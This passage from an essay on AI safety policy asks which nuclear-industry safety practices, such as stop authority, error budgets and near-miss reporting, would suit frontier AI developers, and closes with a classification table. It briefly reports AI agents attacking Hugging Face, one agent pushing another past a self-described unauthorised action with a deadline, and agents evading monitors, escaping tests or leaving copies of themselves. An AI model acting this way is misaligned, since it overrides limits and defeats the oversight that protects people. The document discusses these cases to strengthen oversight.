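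Manheim suggests that companies search for future risks, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and use audits. He also thinks they need to hire people who care about safety, because managers can't create a culture alone. Building that culture would take time, and a company that doubles its staff every year could hire people faster than they can absorb it.

### Culture as something to install

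*Unsafe at any AUC* warns that a company can't simply install a safety culture. The paper rejects the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and argues that extinction warnings distract from harms that arise in particular systems. But it strongly supports the second premise, describing companies that sacrifice safety margins for speed, discourage bad news and reward launches. A company could respond by appointing official critics and writing more documents without changing anything important. The paper cites experiments in which a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not genuine or colleagues treated it as a formality.

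An employee's right to object is worth little unless managers have decided beforehand to accept the consequences of acting on an objection, whether it proves right or wrong. Engineers at Thiokol, which made Challenger's boosters, were allowed to object to the launch but had no power to stop it. They recommended postponing it because of the cold, and their own managers overruled them after pressure from NASA.

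The same paper gives a good reason to think software companies can work this way. Large technology companies already use a discipline called site reliability engineering to keep their services running. A team agrees in advance on an error budget, which is the amount of failure it will tolerate. If a service must be available 99.9 per cent of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is 0.1 per cent of 43,200 minutes, or about 43 minutes of downtime. Once the service has used up its budget, the team can delay new features until the service is reliable again. Senior managers may override the delay, but they have to justify doing so.

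AI developers could set a similar limit on escapes from tests or failures of monitoring, and stop launches when they reach it. The paper warns that reliability engineers accept some failure, while safety engineers try to avoid certain kinds of loss altogether. An AI company would also have to prevent staff from hiding incidents to stay within the limit. Reliability engineering succeeds partly because downtime costs the company money. When an accident would mainly hurt outsiders, a regulator may have to give the company an incentive to prevent it.

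### The wrong nuclear comparison

Gibbons warns that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. American officials have compared the race for advanced AI to the Manhattan Project, which suggests that the main task is to build it first. She wants the government to have time and space to deal with the dangers. She accepts one similarity, that a few individuals have enormous power. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that strangers may later use to harm millions of people.

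Her criticism of the race to build a bomb does not apply to copying maintenance and reporting habits from power stations. Those habits would, if anything, slow a race. But her point about individual power is a serious problem for stop authority, because a chief executive who answers to no regulator can restart a test that an engineer has stopped. She also identifies a limit on what any company's culture can achieve, because much of the harm from AI may happen after release, when other people are using the model.

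### Differences between reactors and AI models

Unlike a reactor, which stays where it was built, an AI model can be copied, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. If one copy has a dangerous tendency, the others probably share it, and during the Hugging Face incident agents also passed discoveries to one another. Nuclear plants can share a design flaw too, as the Babcock & Wilcox reactors did. Copying also has a safety advantage, because a developer can correct every copy it controls almost at once, though it can't correct stolen or published copies.

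AI designs also change much faster than reactor designs. An AI company may replace its model before staff have learned how it fails, whereas a nuclear operator can improve one procedure over decades. Failures in both fields can develop quickly. Agents completed much of the attack on Hugging Face within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone, and OpenAI detected them days later. Reactor accidents can develop within minutes, so reactors have automatic shutdown systems, and AI developers can automate pauses in the same way.

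A power station has one main job, whereas people use the same AI model for medical advice, programming and thousands of other purposes. A developer can't train all its customers the way a plant trains its operators. Safety culture would therefore protect people better during model training and internal testing, which the developer controls, than after release.

Researchers also understand reactors much better than they understand AI models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that small changes in the wording of a test can greatly alter a model's results. The UK's AI Security Institute does not claim that its tests can certify a model as safe. A reactor operator knows which temperatures and pressures to stay within, but AI developers have no comparable measurements that mark the limits of safe operation.

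Models may also work against the safeguards, for example by persuading each other to ignore limits. Reactors can behave unexpectedly, but they can't do this. During the July attack, one agent paused before an action it had described as unauthorised, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

Because AI systems are poorly understood, some nuclear practices are harder to copy and others are more necessary. Reporting odd readings and near misses is most useful when people don't yet know which ones matter, as was the case with small leaks in reactors before Three Mile Island.

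Halting work is often physically simpler in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor needs cooling long after shutdown, while a company can usually pause a training run and save its progress. The company still has to check whether its AI agents have left copies of themselves, messages or stolen passwords elsewhere. A halt also costs money and may help a rival.

The fourth premise therefore holds for habits that govern how people report problems, raise questions and stop work, but it is weaker for practices that require a stable design or known operating limits. The classifications below are judgements about how well each practice would suit a frontier developer.

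| Nuclear practice | Classification | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| One system for recording problems and near misses | Transferable | Would help warnings to reach the people handling a related incident |
| Asking what could go wrong before an unfamiliar job | Transferable | Applies directly to setting up tests and training runs |
| Stop authority | Transferable | Managers must accept the cost in advance, and nobody should restart work without an explanation |
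| Protection for people who raise concerns | Transferable | Should cover all staff, including those without a safety role |
| Emergency drills | Transferable | Companies can rehearse escapes, stolen weights and failed monitoring |
| Automatic shutdown | Needs adaptation | Must account for agents that evade monitors or have already left the test |
| Written procedures | Needs adaptation | Staff must revise them whenever models or methods change |
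| Sharing lessons with other companies | Needs adaptation | Must protect trade secrets and details that would help attackers |
| Peer inspection | Needs adaptation | Inspectors need independence from competitors and more frequent visits |
| Prompt reporting to a regulator | Needs adaptation | Existing AI rules need to cover more near misses |
| Licensed, simulator-trained operators | Needs adaptation | Possible for staff who run dangerous tests, but not for the general public |
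| Measured limits for safe operation | No equivalent yet | Nobody knows which measurements would reliably show that a model is safe |
| Decades of experience with similar designs | No equivalent | Developers replace frontier models within months |
| Control over the hazard throughout its life | No equivalent for published weights | The developer cannot recall or shut down every copy |
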